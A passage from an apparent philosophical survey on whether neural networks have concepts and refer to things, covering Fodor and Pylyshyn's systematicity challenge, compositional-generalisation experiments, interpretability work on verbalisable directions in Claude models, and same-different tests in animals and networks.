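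Coelho Mollo and Millière's solution combines a causal connection to things with a function that concerns the world. The causal connection can pass through other people. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they have heard or read about it, and training text could connect a language model to uranium in the same way. Predicting the next word doesn't give the model a function that concerns the world, because success depends only on the text. But when developers train a model on human rankings of its answers, truthfulness is often one of the standards for ranking. The model then acquires the function of producing true statements, so a false answer misrepresents the world.

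The problem raised by the careless labeller also applies to this solution. People who rank answers can reward only what they believe to be true, so training might give the model the function of producing answers that people accept rather than true ones. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises the question of what reference achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that these models understand, but reference would at least make the models' states correct or incorrect, as the states of early vision may be.

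Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) defend the claim in their title, *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, with two premises. The first is that words have meaning only if suitable intentions lie behind them. If Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", her intention determines whether she means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. The second is that language models have no such intentions. Sita needn't be able to put her intention into words, because Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept implicit attitudes that encode information nonconceptually, but they deny that language models have even these.

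One of their reasons is that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whichever meaning is intended. This is true only of the initial vector. As Coelho Mollo and Millière explain, language models represent words differently depending on context, so later vectors for "bat" can differ between a sentence about caves and one about cricket.

Another of their reasons is stronger. A community could have texts exactly like ours but mean something different by every word. A model trained on those texts would end up with the same weights as one trained on ours, so the weights alone can't determine what its words mean. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept this, because they think content also depends on causes and history. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen likewise argue that a model can refer to the mathematician Peano by picking up his name from people who used it to refer to him. Hattiangadi and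 Schoubye reply that borrowing a name requires an intention to use it as others do. For example, someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark isn't using it to refer to the emperor.

They explain the apparent meaning of a chatbot's answers by comparing them to an ant's trail in the sand that happens to look like an English sentence. A passer-by may read the trail as if someone had written it. They call the result "ersatz meaning", and agree that readers can gain knowledge from a chatbot by reading its answers as if someone had written them.

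Søgaard sorts the dispute into five positions and adds a sixth of his own:

| Position | Does a language model capture how words relate to one another? | Do its words refer to things? | A supporter, according to Søgaard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | Searle |
| 2 | Yes | No | Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill |
| 3 | Yes | Yes, because its internal structure matches the world's | Søgaard in earlier work |
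| 4 | Yes | Yes, through a chain of earlier speakers | Mandelkern and Linzen |
| 5 | Yes | Only in chatbots trained on human feedback | Coelho Mollo and Millière |
| 6 | Yes | Yes, through both structure and outside causes | Søgaard in 2025 |

His evidence for structure is that researchers can use simple mappings to match one language's word vectors with another's, or with an image network's vectors. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that matches between structures are too easy to find to fix reference by themselves.

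Søgaard objects to the fifth position by imagining a model already so good that training on feedback changes none of its weights. The model before this training and the chatbot after it would be identical, yet only the chatbot's words would refer to anything, which he finds absurd. But anyone who ties content to history already accepts such results, as with the trained fruit sorter and its lucky double. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't quite hold the fifth position, since they suggest that a model without human feedback may refer to things in limited domains. It might do so when its prompt contains examples of a task with a factual answer, or when it has learned the rules of a board game from records of moves.

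### Pictures and actions

A photograph of a pear depends on the pear, so an image classifier can be connected to the world without relying on anyone's words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's first premise also applies less easily to the classifier, because a hidden activation isn't a word in a public language, though the printed label "pear" may need someone's intention to mean what it does.

Coelho Mollo and Millière nevertheless doubt that training on pictures is enough. Their example is CLIP, a network that learned to match images with their captions. They find nothing in this training that gives CLIP a function concerning the world, because success depends on whether a picture and a caption belong together. By the same reasoning, a classifier trained on carefully checked labels might have a stronger claim to such a function, since the people who check the labels are supposed to say what each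 picture shows.

Giving a language model a body doesn't guarantee that its words refer to anything either. In a system called SayCan, a language model breaks a request for an apple into steps such as finding one and picking it up, and a robot carries them out. But the robot's successes and failures don't train the language model, so Coelho Mollo and Millière think the robot's body contributes nothing to what the model's words refer to. They contrast SayCan with an agent that Felix Hill and colleagues trained in a virtual room in 2020. The agent looked at an unfamiliar object and received the text "This is a dax". It earned a reward only if it picked up the dax after the objects had moved, so its training depended on whether it connected the word with the right object.

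The distinction between text models and agents has also become less clear. Coelho Mollo and Millière have since noted that language models now handle more kinds of data and are more often part of systems that use tools.

Searle had already considered a robot in 1980. He argued that its camera signals would reach the man in the Chinese room as more symbols, and that the man could send out symbols that moved the robot's arms without knowing what they did. The agent in the virtual room is a harder case for Searle, because its successes and failures changed the rules it followed. McDowell could at least ask whether the agent is a subject. But for someone who thinks original content requires consciousness, learning to pick up a dax makes no difference unless the agent also experiences something.

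## Whether networks recombine and reuse what they discriminate

The agent that learned to pick up a dax connected one new word with one object. Evans, Camp and Shea all require concepts to recombine. Networks that process sentences are a good place to look for recombination, because the words in one sentence also occur in others.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn used this feature of sentences to argue that neural networks are poor theories of the mind. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, illustrate the argument with introductions:

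1. Anyone who can understand "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" can also understand "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". Nobody has a "punctate" mind, which copes with the first sentence and is stumped by the second.
2. A system of symbols explains this. It represents the first sentence as I(a, b, c), where I stands for introducing and the small letters for the three people. To build this formula, it needs all four symbols and a rule for arranging them, and the same symbols and rule also produce I(b, c, a).
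3. A neural network needn't have such parts. One pattern of activation could stand for the whole of the first sentence, and training could produce that pattern without producing one for the second.
4. A network therefore doesn't explain why thought is systematic. If it happens to implement a system of symbols, the symbols do the explaining.

Inference works similarly. A system of symbols derives "someone introduced Bill to Claire" from I(a, b, c) by replacing a with a variable, and the rule applies whoever a is.

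Fodor and Pylyshyn allow that a network could behave systematically. Goodale and Mascarenhas imagine a language with only four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A machine could store them as a list, and an observer could then fill in every cell of a grid like the one for ripe and bruised fruit. But if every such machine stored all four, the list wouldn't explain why none stored only three. Fodor and Pylyshyn ask why it is no accident that thoughts recombine, which is a different matter from requiring them to recombine, as Evans's generality constraint does.

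One objection is that a system of symbols can have gaps too. Its designer could add a rule that a may occur only in first place, which would allow I(a, b, c) and forbid I(b, a, c). Goodale and Mascarenhas accept this, but reply that the extra rule would need a special reason, whereas a network needs extra work to avoid gaps. The argument therefore compares what each kind of system does by default. A network could meet the challenge if its design or training made gaps just as unnatural.

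Paul Smolensky, who defended neural networks in the original debate, agreed that getting systematicity from them takes ingenuity. He proposed giving a vector to each word and each role in a sentence, then multiplying each word's vector by the vector for its role. Suppose Ann is (1, 0), Bill is (0, 1), the role of seeing is (1, 1) and the role of being seen is (1, −1). Multiplying each of Ann's numbers by each number for seeing gives (1, 1, 0, 0). Doing the same with Bill and being seen gives (0, 0, 1, −1). Their sum, (1, 1, 1, −1), stands for "Ann saw Bill", while "Bill saw Ann" comes out as (1, −1, 1, 1). Adding the vectors without multiplying them would give both sentences the same code. The network can also recover who did the seeing by multiplying each half of the code by (1, 1), adding the results within each half, and dividing each sum by two. For the first sentence, this gives (1,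 0), the vector for Ann.

A network of this sort contains the parts that Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for, but only because its designer put them there. This leaves open whether ordinary training can produce something similar.

### Learning made-up languages

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested whether networks recombine what they learn in 2018 with SCAN, a set of simple commands such as "walk twice" that a network must turn into sequences of actions. The recurrent networks of the time, which read a command one word at a time, were almost always right when tested on a random sample of the commands. But if "jump" had appeared in training only by itself, they almost never carried out "jump twice" correctly, even though they had learned "walk twice" and "run twice".

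Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, do better. Millière and Buckner distinguish putting a known word into a familiar structure from building a structure that never occurred in training. On artificial test sets, standard transformers were nearly perfect at the first but failed almost completely at the second, for example when a sentence contained more nested phrases than any training sentence. Later work traced part of this failure to accidental features of the tests, such as a link between a structure and its position in the sentence. When researchers adjusted the training data to remove such links without changing what the sentences meant, the transformers improved significantly.

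In 2023 Lake and Baroni trained a transformer on tiny languages that translate made-up words into rows of coloured discs, in what they took to be an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) report in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* that the experiment used eight words, six colours and 100,000 training episodes, each with its own language. In one language, "fep" might mean a blue disc and "blicket" might mean "three times", so "fep blicket" means three blue discs. In each episode, the network received a few translated examples and an untranslated phrase as a single input. Its weights stayed fixed after training, so it had to work out each new language from the examples in its input, much as a chatbot can pick up a task from its prompt.

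The main test resembled the one with "jump". One colour word appeared in the examples only by itself, and the questions combined it with words for operations. According to Millière and Buckner, the network was about as accurate as the people who took the same test and made similar mistakes to theirs.

### Why the critics think the challenge still stands

Goodale and Mascarenhas tested a version of this network that Lake and Baroni had described as perfectly systematic. They kept the examples and changed the question. One new question had the form "red surround blue after blue thrice". To answer it:

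1. "Red surround blue" gives red, blue, red.
2. "Blue thrice" gives blue, blue, blue.
3. "After" puts the second group first, so the answer is blue, blue, blue, red, blue, red.

The network had handled a question that differed from this one only in using "blue" instead of "red". Goodale and Mascarenhas tried the new question with 4,320 ways of matching words to colours and operations, and the network answered correctly in 46% of cases. Its score rose to 64% when they shuffled the examples, which should have made no difference. Even if answers based on another way of grouping the words also count as correct, the scores are 70% and 86%. With the examples in their fixed order, the network was right 62% of the time when the word it had seen only by itself meant green, but 16% when that word meant yellow.

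They also generated 100 questions at random. The network answered 51 of them correctly under every matching of words to meanings, and 25 under none.

Changing an operation caused further failures. During training, operations had always produced between two and eight discs. The network could learn a word for repeating a disc three times, but not one for repeating it nine times or showing it once. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new network without operations that produced four discs, it couldn't reliably learn "four times", although it had seen shorter and longer repetitions.

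Woydt and colleagues question even the successes. In 179 of the 200 episodes that Lake and Baroni used for validation, the combination of operations had already occurred in training, if one ignores which words and colours stood for what. The network could therefore have memorised the combinations and learned only to fill in the labels. It also did badly on some of these episodes. In the worst one, it answered 41% of the questions correctly, partly because it treated a word for "twice" as "three times".

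These results show that the network isn't perfectly systematic. But Goodale and Mascarenhas didn't test people, so the results don't establish that people would do better on every new question. An adult who understood "three times" and "five times" could presumably learn "four times". It is less clear that people would do better on the nested questions, since people also made mistakes on Lake and Baroni's original questions. Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that occasional errors are compatible with a systematic ability. For example, someone might stumble over a sentence about Bill because she once had a bad experience with a man called Bill. But defenders of the network could say the same about its errors, unless there is a way to tell which errors reflect an inability.

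Goodale and Mascarenhas also conclude that current networks without special built-in constraints neither behave systematically nor explain systematicity. This conclusion goes beyond their experiments, which used one small transformer and retrained versions of it. The only result they give for a large language model on this task is GPT-4's score of 58%, which Lake and Baroni reported in 2023 and which is too old to show what current models can do.

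Fodor and Pylyshyn's point about explanation would stand even if a network scored perfectly. Woydt and colleagues observe that a single systematic network wouldn't refute them, since they never denied that someone could build one. A training method that reliably produced systematic networks would challenge them more, because the absence of gaps would then follow from the method. Whether a method does this depends partly on what happens inside the networks it produces.

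### How transformers keep track of who did what

Several recent studies have found something like Smolensky's parts in networks whose designers didn't build them in. Millière and Buckner describe a mechanism in language models that tracks which things go together. Given the sentence "Ann lives in Paris and Bill lives in Rome," a model could add one vector to its states for Ann and Paris and another to its states for Bill and Rome, so that later layers could match each person with the right city. In another study, transformers trained on an artificial task learned to store values under variable names and look them up. Researchers have also identified which parts of a transformer find the arguments of a function and which keep track of their positions in one artificial task.

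These results are the best reply to the third step of Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument, because the same vector can link any person with any city. The classicist can answer that such a network has learned to implement symbols. Millière (2024), in *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning*, thinks this answer makes it too easy for a system to count as having a language of thought. In a symbol system, a slot works the same way whatever fills it. In trained networks, the regions of activation space that serve as slots are not always independent of their contents, and Millière concludes that this independence comes in degrees.

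Nicholas Shea distinguishes two kinds of computation. In the first, a step is right only because of what it is about. The inference from "it is raining" to "the ground is wet" depends on what rain does, and it fails if we replace "raining" with "Tuesday". In the second, a step works whatever the content. From "it is raining and it is Tuesday" we can conclude "it is raining", and the same step works for any other pair of facts.

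A computation of the first sort is content-specific. The trained dispositions of a basic image classifier are of this sort, and philosophers have often assumed that networks can't perform any other kind. The fruit sorter performs only this kind, since its connection weights of 4 and 2 would be useless if its inputs measured weight and height.

Shea argues that some modern networks do more than discriminate. His examples include systems that learn from rewards and store memories of past situations. Such a system compares each new situation with every stored memory using the same measure of similarity, whatever the memories are about. Language models also contain induction heads, components that find earlier occurrences of the current word and copy what came next. If a story mentions someone called Zorvik Plem and later repeats "Zorvik", an induction head makes "Plem" more likely to follow.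 It can do this with names that never appeared in training.

Millière treats the difference as a matter of degree because nothing in a network's design separates the two kinds of computation. A mechanism can apply to almost any content and still work better with some content than others. Language models have been more accurate on reasoning problems with familiar and plausible subject matter, as people are. A valid argument about flowers and plants is easier to follow than one of the same form about made-up objects. If human reasoning is only partly independent of content, a network's partial independence doesn't by itself show that it lacks concepts. But the answer to whether a state can recombine may be a measured success rate instead of a yes or no.

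### Concepts, proxies and features

Philosophers who ask whether networks have concepts have reached different verdicts, partly because they look for different abilities.

Cameron Buckner argued in 2018 that image networks perform what he calls transformational abstraction. Photographs of chairs differ in ways that don't affect whether something is a chair, such as angle and lighting. Each layer of a convolutional network turns the picture into a format that these differences affect less, until pictures of chairs lie close together in the activation space and apart from pictures of tables. Buckner connects this with an old puzzle about general ideas. John Locke described an idea of a triangle that is no particular kind of triangle, and George Berkeley objected that he couldn't form such an idea. A region of activation space can cover triangles of every kind, while each point in it corresponds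 to a particular one, so the network doesn't need an impossible triangle that is every kind at once.

This explains well how a network can group things that look very different. It explains recombination less well, since a network could have a region for triangles and a region for red things without being able to use either in a further thought.

Florian Boge uses the term "functional concept proxies" for substructures in a network that sometimes give it abilities like those that concepts give people. The term leaves open whether the network has concepts. Boge is interested in what happens when a network that scientists use succeeds through a proxy for something no scientist has noticed. He calls this the "Actually Smart Hans" problem, after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's posture. The network Boge worries about has instead found a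 real pattern that people can't understand.

Timo Freiesleben and Tim Räz have doubts about the evidence for concepts. Freiesleben accepts that networks may learn human concepts, and others that people don't have, but finds that the evidence goes against the common idea that a network keeps each human concept in its own unit. Räz questions the methods for finding concepts in hidden layers. To look for a concept of stripes, for example, a researcher might collect striped pictures, find the direction in activation space that separates them from other pictures, and check whether moving along it raises the score for "zebra". But the same pictures can be examples of more than one concept. If most of them show black and white stripes, the direction might stand for strong contrast. Räz thinks that combining several methods and using artificial pictures could reduce this problem. He also thinks the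 methods show that networks can learn non-trivial relations between concepts, so he mainly doubts whether researchers can tell which concepts these are.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, are more willing to speak of concepts. They divide understanding into three tiers:

- In conceptual understanding, a model has a feature that brings together the different ways in which something can appear.
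- In state-of-the-world understanding, it connects features with one another, as when it links Michael Jordan with basketball, and updates its connections as things change.
- In principled understanding, it finds a rule behind many facts and no longer needs to store them separately.

Their main example of the first tier is a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge's name, descriptions of the bridge in several languages and photographs of it. Its strongest responses are only to that bridge, which is evidence that it isn't a feature for bridges or landmarks in general. It also affects what the model writes. When researchers turned it up, the model named the bridge when asked which food at McDonald's has the most calories.

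For the third tier, Beckmann and Queloz point to grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones, then suddenly does well on both after much more training. The network often becomes simpler as this happens, as one would expect if it had replaced a list of answers with a rule. But they also stress that language models can run several mechanisms for the same task in parallel, and think this makes the models' understanding radically different from a person's.

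The bridge feature meets a much stricter standard than sorting does, because it picks out the same thing in words and in pictures. On Evans's account, it would still need to combine with other features. Turning it up made the model mention the bridge where it didn't belong, which shows only that the feature affects what the model says. A better test would replace one feature with another and see whether the model then drew the right conclusions about what the new feature represents.

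### Changing what a model is ready to say

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, carried out tests of this kind on Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. They began by looking for internal states that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. Their method, the Jacobian lens, works as follows:

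1. Choose a layer, and calculate how a small change in its activations would change the final layer, both at the current word and at later ones.
2. Average the result over a thousand different texts. This removes effects that depend on one particular context.
3. Combine the average with the fixed step that turns the final layer into a score for each word. The result is one direction in the chosen layer for every word in the model's vocabulary (strictly, for every token, which may be only part of a word).

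An activation that lies far along the direction for "spider" makes the model more disposed to say "spider" at some point. About 25 such directions are usually active at once in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the activations that one can build from a few of these directions. The J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activations.

The researchers then swapped one direction for another. Given the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer, but its direction is active in the middle layers. Replacing it with the direction for "ant" changed the answer to "6". Across 50 questions with a hidden middle step like this, the swap produced the answer that fitted the replacement 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller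 Haiku 4.5.

This could happen if the direction for "spider" already contained some of the direction for "8". To check, the researchers also swapped the answers. Swapping the animals took effect at an earlier stage of processing than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model first identified the animal and then used it to find the number.

Another experiment comes close to testing recombination. The researchers replaced the direction for "France" with the one for "China" in questions about the country's capital, language and continent. The same swap produced the right answer for China each time. They then tried 12 swaps on each of 16 questions about countries, months, animals and numbers. The swaps succeeded in 76 of the 192 cases (40%), and in 101 (53%) when the researchers doubled their strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers, and most failures involved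 a word whose direction had been only weakly active before the swap.

A success rate of 40% falls well short of Evans's requirement that every combination be possible. But a failed swap doesn't show that the model can't have the thought, since it can answer the ordinary question about China. The failure may only show that the direction for a word poorly matches the state the model uses. The successes are more informative, because several processes that had been processing France used the same replacement correctly, as one would expect if the state for a country worked as a component.

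### What the model does without these states

The researchers also found tasks on which the swap made no difference. They gave the model passages in one language, without naming the language, and replaced the direction for its name. With a Spanish passage and the direction for "French", the results were as follows:

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
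| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language, after a French sentence has been added | Yes | Yes |

The pattern was similar for eight passages. The model must have had information about the language in every task, or it couldn't have kept writing Spanish. The direction for "Spanish" was also active in every task, but it affected only some of them.

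In a second experiment, the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width. It broke its lines in about the right place, although no directions for numbers were active. When asked how many characters a line had, the model answered "46", and these directions became active. Replacing the directions for the forties with those for the sixties changed the answer to "65", but the same replacement had no effect on where the model broke its lines.

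Removing the ten most active directions at every word had an equally uneven effect. In the strongest version, the model failed almost every question with a hidden middle step. It also became much worse at translating, completing analogies and writing sonnets. It was still about as good as before at judging whether a sentence was grammatical, telling favourable texts from unfavourable ones and answering multiple-choice exam questions.

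The researchers work on models made by their own company, but others have begun to check the results. Neel Nanda, who leads a similar team at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights. His report appears with a commentary by two neuroscientists in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

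### A divide between conceptual and nonconceptual states?

The model uses its count of characters for one routine purpose without making it available for others, as the visual system does with zero-crossings in Marr's theory of vision. Shea's example of speech sounds, which people can sort without having concepts of them, is similar. The J-space, by contrast, is somewhat like concepts as Shea describes them, because it connects many specialised processes with flexible reasoning. There is also some evidence that the model meets Camp's second requirement. When the researchers asked it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, the direction for "orange" was active, although neither the sentence nor the instruction contained the word.

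Unlike zero-crossings, however, which a person can't bring to mind by trying, the model's count became available in response to a simple question. This suggests that the same information can be on either side of the divide. That fits the state view, although the experiments don't rule out a difference in content as well.

Ambiguous words provide some evidence that the formats differ too. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model blends of two country names, such as 60% of one and 40% of the other. In the early layers, the activation followed the proportions of the blend, but from a little over a third of the way through the model, it settled sharply on one country or the other. The early layers therefore behave somewhat like Block's iconic representations. Dehaene and colleagues find a related pattern in the J-space directions, a few of which are very strongly active and the rest hardly at all.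 They note that one would expect this from a continuous system that imitates symbols. But sharp boundaries aren't enough for concepts, since speech perception has them as well.

The results on exam questions are the clearest sign that the two divides don't coincide. A question about history or chemistry seems to require concepts if anything does, yet the model could still answer multiple-choice questions after its most active J-space directions were removed. Gurnee and colleagues say they can't predict which tasks will depend on the J-space. They modelled it on theories of conscious access in people, and whether a state is conscious doesn't settle whether it is conceptual.

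The method also finds only what a single token can name. A concept that takes several words, such as "prompt injection", shows up as separate pieces, and one that has no name may not show up at all. If a network had concepts that it couldn't put into words, as an ape might, sorting states by their readiness for speech would wrongly class those concepts as nonconceptual. The states outside the J-space might also have no content, since a state can be hard to put into words without having correctness conditions.

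The lens gives a list of words without showing how they fit together, which is what matters most for Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. If "Ann", "Bill" and "introduced" are all active, the list is the same whether Ann introduced Bill or Bill introduced Ann. Gurnee and colleagues think it plausible that the model adds a structure that their method can't detect, and leave the search for it to future work. The vectors that link people with cities are one candidate. A researcher could look for them while the model works out an answer, swap the vectors for Ann and Bill without changing the words, and see whether the model then concludes that Bill introduced Ann.

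## Behavioural tests for animals and networks

Researchers might swap a language model's representation of Ann for its representation of Bill, but they can't do this in a pigeon's brain, so they study animals mainly through behaviour. They train an animal to respond to certain things, then change the task to see whether it learned more than the original response. They can give networks the same tests. The fruit sorter is a useful check on these tests, because any test it could pass requires only a learned discrimination.

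### New photographs

In 1964 Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland showed pigeons a varied collection of photographs and rewarded pecking with grain only when a photograph had people in it. The pigeons learned the task quickly and also responded correctly to photographs they had never seen. Because pigeons can memorise hundreds of pictures, the new photographs were needed to test for transfer, the extension of a learned response to new instances. The sorting account of concepts requires transfer.

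Dittrich and Adam (2010) report that Herrnstein and Loveland first suggested that the pigeons already had a concept of people and applied it to the photographs. Dittrich and Adam doubt that we can assume this. Birds and mammals last shared an ancestor about 310 million years ago, and their visual systems have developed separately since, so a pigeon may not see a photograph of a person as a person.

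Other researchers looked for a simple clue, such as brightness, that could explain the pigeons' success, and didn't find one. But a pigeon could combine several clues. Cook, Wright and Drachman (2013) conclude that pigeons probably reduce complicated picture categories to a few visual features or dimensions. Even Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976) describe acorns as a region marked off by values on a set of visual variables. The fruit sorter's decision boundary marks off ripe fruit in the same way, with two variables, and the sorter also works on new fruit.

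Castellano (2018), in *Concepts: Neither Representations nor Abilities but Rules*, imagines a case similar to Brandom's parrot, in which a cat is trained to hold up a sign reading "dog" whenever it meets a dog. The cat would pass a transfer test if it also held up the sign for unfamiliar dogs, but Castellano sees no reason to think that it represents them as dogs.

Image classifiers routinely pass transfer tests, since engineers measure their accuracy on pictures kept out of training. Testing where a network stops applying a label reveals more. *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026) introduced 90 new visual concepts to five vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, and included up to 20 increasingly altered versions of each original object. Larger alterations affected the models and people in similar ways, but the models kept applying the new labels to things that people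 rejected. This shows that the models and people had learned different categories from the same examples, which a test with only clear cases would have missed. It doesn't prove the models wrong, since the words were invented.

### Same and different

Sameness is a relation between two objects, unlike redness, which is a property of one. A creature that can recognise sameness in any pair has something more like a reusable component of thought, so testing for this ability is relevant to accounts that require concepts to be recombinable.

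In 2001 Martin Giurfa and colleagues tested honeybees in a Y-shaped maze. A bee saw a sample at the entrance, such as a blue disc, and then chose between a blue arm and a yellow one. Only the arm that matched the sample contained sugar solution. After bees had learned to match colours, the researchers gave them striped patterns they had not seen in training. The bees chose the matching stripes more often than chance. Bees trained to match smells also went on to match colours, and other bees learned to choose whichever option differed from the sample.

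The fruit sorter would fail this test because it keeps no record of the previous fruit. But a fairly simple addition might be enough to pass it. A bee could hold a brief trace of the sample and fly towards whatever fits the trace best. This would be a content-independent step in Shea's sense, because it works for stripes as well as colours. The bee wouldn't need to represent sameness or use it for anything besides choosing an arm.

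Image networks had much more trouble. Ricci, Kim and Serre (2018), in *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*, trained nine networks on each of 23 visual puzzles. The networks did well on many puzzles about position, such as whether the largest of three shapes lay between the others, but they did consistently worse on those about sameness. In the hardest puzzle, one shape was a mirror image of the other. People had learned the rule from about six examples on average, but the best network was still close to chance after a million.

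The puzzles also differed in how they looked, so the researchers designed a fairer comparison. They labelled the same pictures of two small black-and-white patterns in two ways, by whether the patterns were identical and by whether they lay side by side or one above the other. Each network could train on up to 20 million pictures. Networks always learned to tell the arrangements apart immediately. When the pictures were more than 60 pixels wide, accuracy never rose above chance in over half the attempts to learn sameness.

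Ricci and colleagues suggest that the successful networks learned to subtract one part of a picture from another. Suppose each pattern has two pixels, with 1 for white and 0 for black. Subtracting (1, 0) from (1, 0) gives (0, 0), so the patterns match, while subtracting (0, 1) from (1, 0) gives (1, −1), so they differ. This works for any two patterns, but the network needs separate filters for each way the patterns can be arranged in the picture. A pattern four pixels wide fits in 3,249 places (57 × 57) in a picture 60 pixels wide, and in 31,329 places (177 × 177) in one 180 pixels wide. Such a network could therefore handle new patterns without having a general rule for sameness.

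In follow-up work, the researchers found no transfer to new objects after hundreds of thousands of examples. They contrasted this with an experiment in which newborn ducklings learned sameness from a single example.

*A brain-inspired object-based attention network for multiobject recognition and visual reasoning* reports that deeper networks score above 99% on the basic puzzle, although a shallower one stays at chance. So it was too strong to conclude that networks without feedback connections can't learn sameness at all, as some later writers did, according to *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*. The scores don't by themselves show how a network would do on new kinds of object.

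### Separating new objects from new kinds of object

Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues made that distinction in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023). They built four sets of pictures: squiggles, handwritten characters, coloured shapes and photographs of objects. For each set, they trained networks on pairs made from 1,200 objects and tested them on pairs made from 100 others. They then tested each network on the other three sets.

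Networks that began with random weights stayed at chance on new squiggles. A transformer that had first learned to match images with captions did much better:

| Trained on | New squiggles | New characters | New coloured shapes | New photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 99.6% | 97.7% | 99.1% | 96.7% |
| Characters | 55.3% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 91.2% |
| Coloured shapes | 50.0% | 55.4% | 100% | 100% |
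| Photographs | 50.0% | 68.0% | 99.8% | 100% |

*(Median accuracy over five training runs. Guessing would score 50%.)*

The last row shows that a test on new objects can be misleading. After training on photographs, the network judged new photographs perfectly but was at chance on squiggles. Tartaglini and colleagues found that transformers generally compare colour or texture, and learn to compare shape only when colour and texture are missing. A network trained on photographs may therefore have learned something closer to "same colours" than "same". The network trained on squiggles is more likely to have learned sameness, although one of its five training runs transferred much less well.

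The way a network learns also matters. Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, returned to the small networks that had failed in 2018 and trained them on ten versions of the task, each with its own type of shape. With ordinary training, they mostly stayed at chance. The researchers then used the same examples for meta-learning, which looks for good starting weights θ instead of final ones. For each task t, the procedure takes a step

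φₜ = θ − α∇Lₜ(θ),

where Lₜ is the loss on a few practice examples and α is the learning rate. It then adjusts θ so that the new weights φₜ do well on further examples of that task. When the researchers left one type of shape out of training and tested a six-layer network on it, accuracy was about 95% or higher for seven of the ten types. So the 2018 failures didn't show that these networks were incapable of the task. But practising on a few examples is part of this method, which makes it a different achievement from judging a new kind of shape unaided.

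Very different procedures can produce the same answers, so Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, looked inside transformers that had learned the task. In the successful ones, early layers mainly processed each object separately and later layers compared the objects. By changing an object's colour inside the network without changing its shape, the researchers could turn a "different" answer into "same". They also gave both objects the same colour vector, one that the network had never produced. The network usually answered "same" if the vector was a sum of familiar ones, but not if it was random. The comparison therefore worked for some new values, but not for everything the network could represent.

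### Matching one relation with another

In a relational match-to-sample test, the subject has to match relations instead of objects. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Object or Relation?*, gave vision-language models a version that works as follows:

1. The model sees two pictures with the same made-up name. Each might show a small, a large and another small object, with different shapes in each picture.
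2. It then sees two more pictures and has to say which of them also has that name.
3. One repeats the small-large-small pattern with new objects. The other reuses objects from the first two pictures in a different pattern.

Neither answer is wrong, so the test measures a preference. Young children and apes tend to choose the familiar objects, while adults tend to choose the pattern. When the models answered directly, GPT-5.4-mini chose the pattern in 32% of trials and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 43%. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 always chose it. When the pattern was a harder relation, having the same number of things, GPT-5.4's rate of choosing it fell to 82.5%.

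Minegishi and colleagues found that, in the models they could examine, early layers grouped the pictures by their objects and later layers by their patterns. Disabling the components that favoured the pattern also hurt performance on ARC-AGI-1, a separate set of visual puzzles, more than disabling random components did. This is some evidence that the models use the same states for more than one task, which Evans and Camp would require.

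The choices alone are weaker evidence. Three objects can have five patterns of colour (all the same, all different, or any one of the three as the odd one out) and five patterns of size, which makes 25 combinations. A classifier trained to sort pictures into 25 classes could pass the test by choosing the picture in the same class as the samples. It would treat "small-large-small" as one more label and might not use it for anything else. Testing the classifier on a pattern that was missing from its training would reveal this.

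### Noticing one's own mistakes

None of these tests asks whether a creature can tell when it has gone wrong. Allen (1999), in *Animal Concepts Revisited*, makes this part of the evidence for concepts. He thinks we can reasonably credit an animal with a concept of X if it:

1. systematically tells some Xs from some non-Xs;
2. can detect some of its own errors in doing so; and
3. can learn to do better as a result of detecting them.

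Allen thinks his conditions could be good evidence, but he doesn't offer them as a definition. Blood on someone's socks can be good evidence of murder, although the definition of murder doesn't mention socks. To detect a mistake, an animal needs something to compare its response with, and Allen argues that this standard must represent the world independently of what the animal perceives at that moment. This connects his criterion with Camp's requirement that a thinker be able to represent absent things.

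Allen contrasts such animals with ants that carry dead nestmates out of the nest. The ants respond to an acid that dead ants give off, and treat a living ant the same way if it has the acid on it. Young vervet monkeys are more promising, because they sometimes give the alarm call for the wrong predator but make fewer mistakes as they get older. This would meet Allen's third condition if the young monkeys noticed their mistakes, but not if their calls improved only because of how older monkeys reacted.

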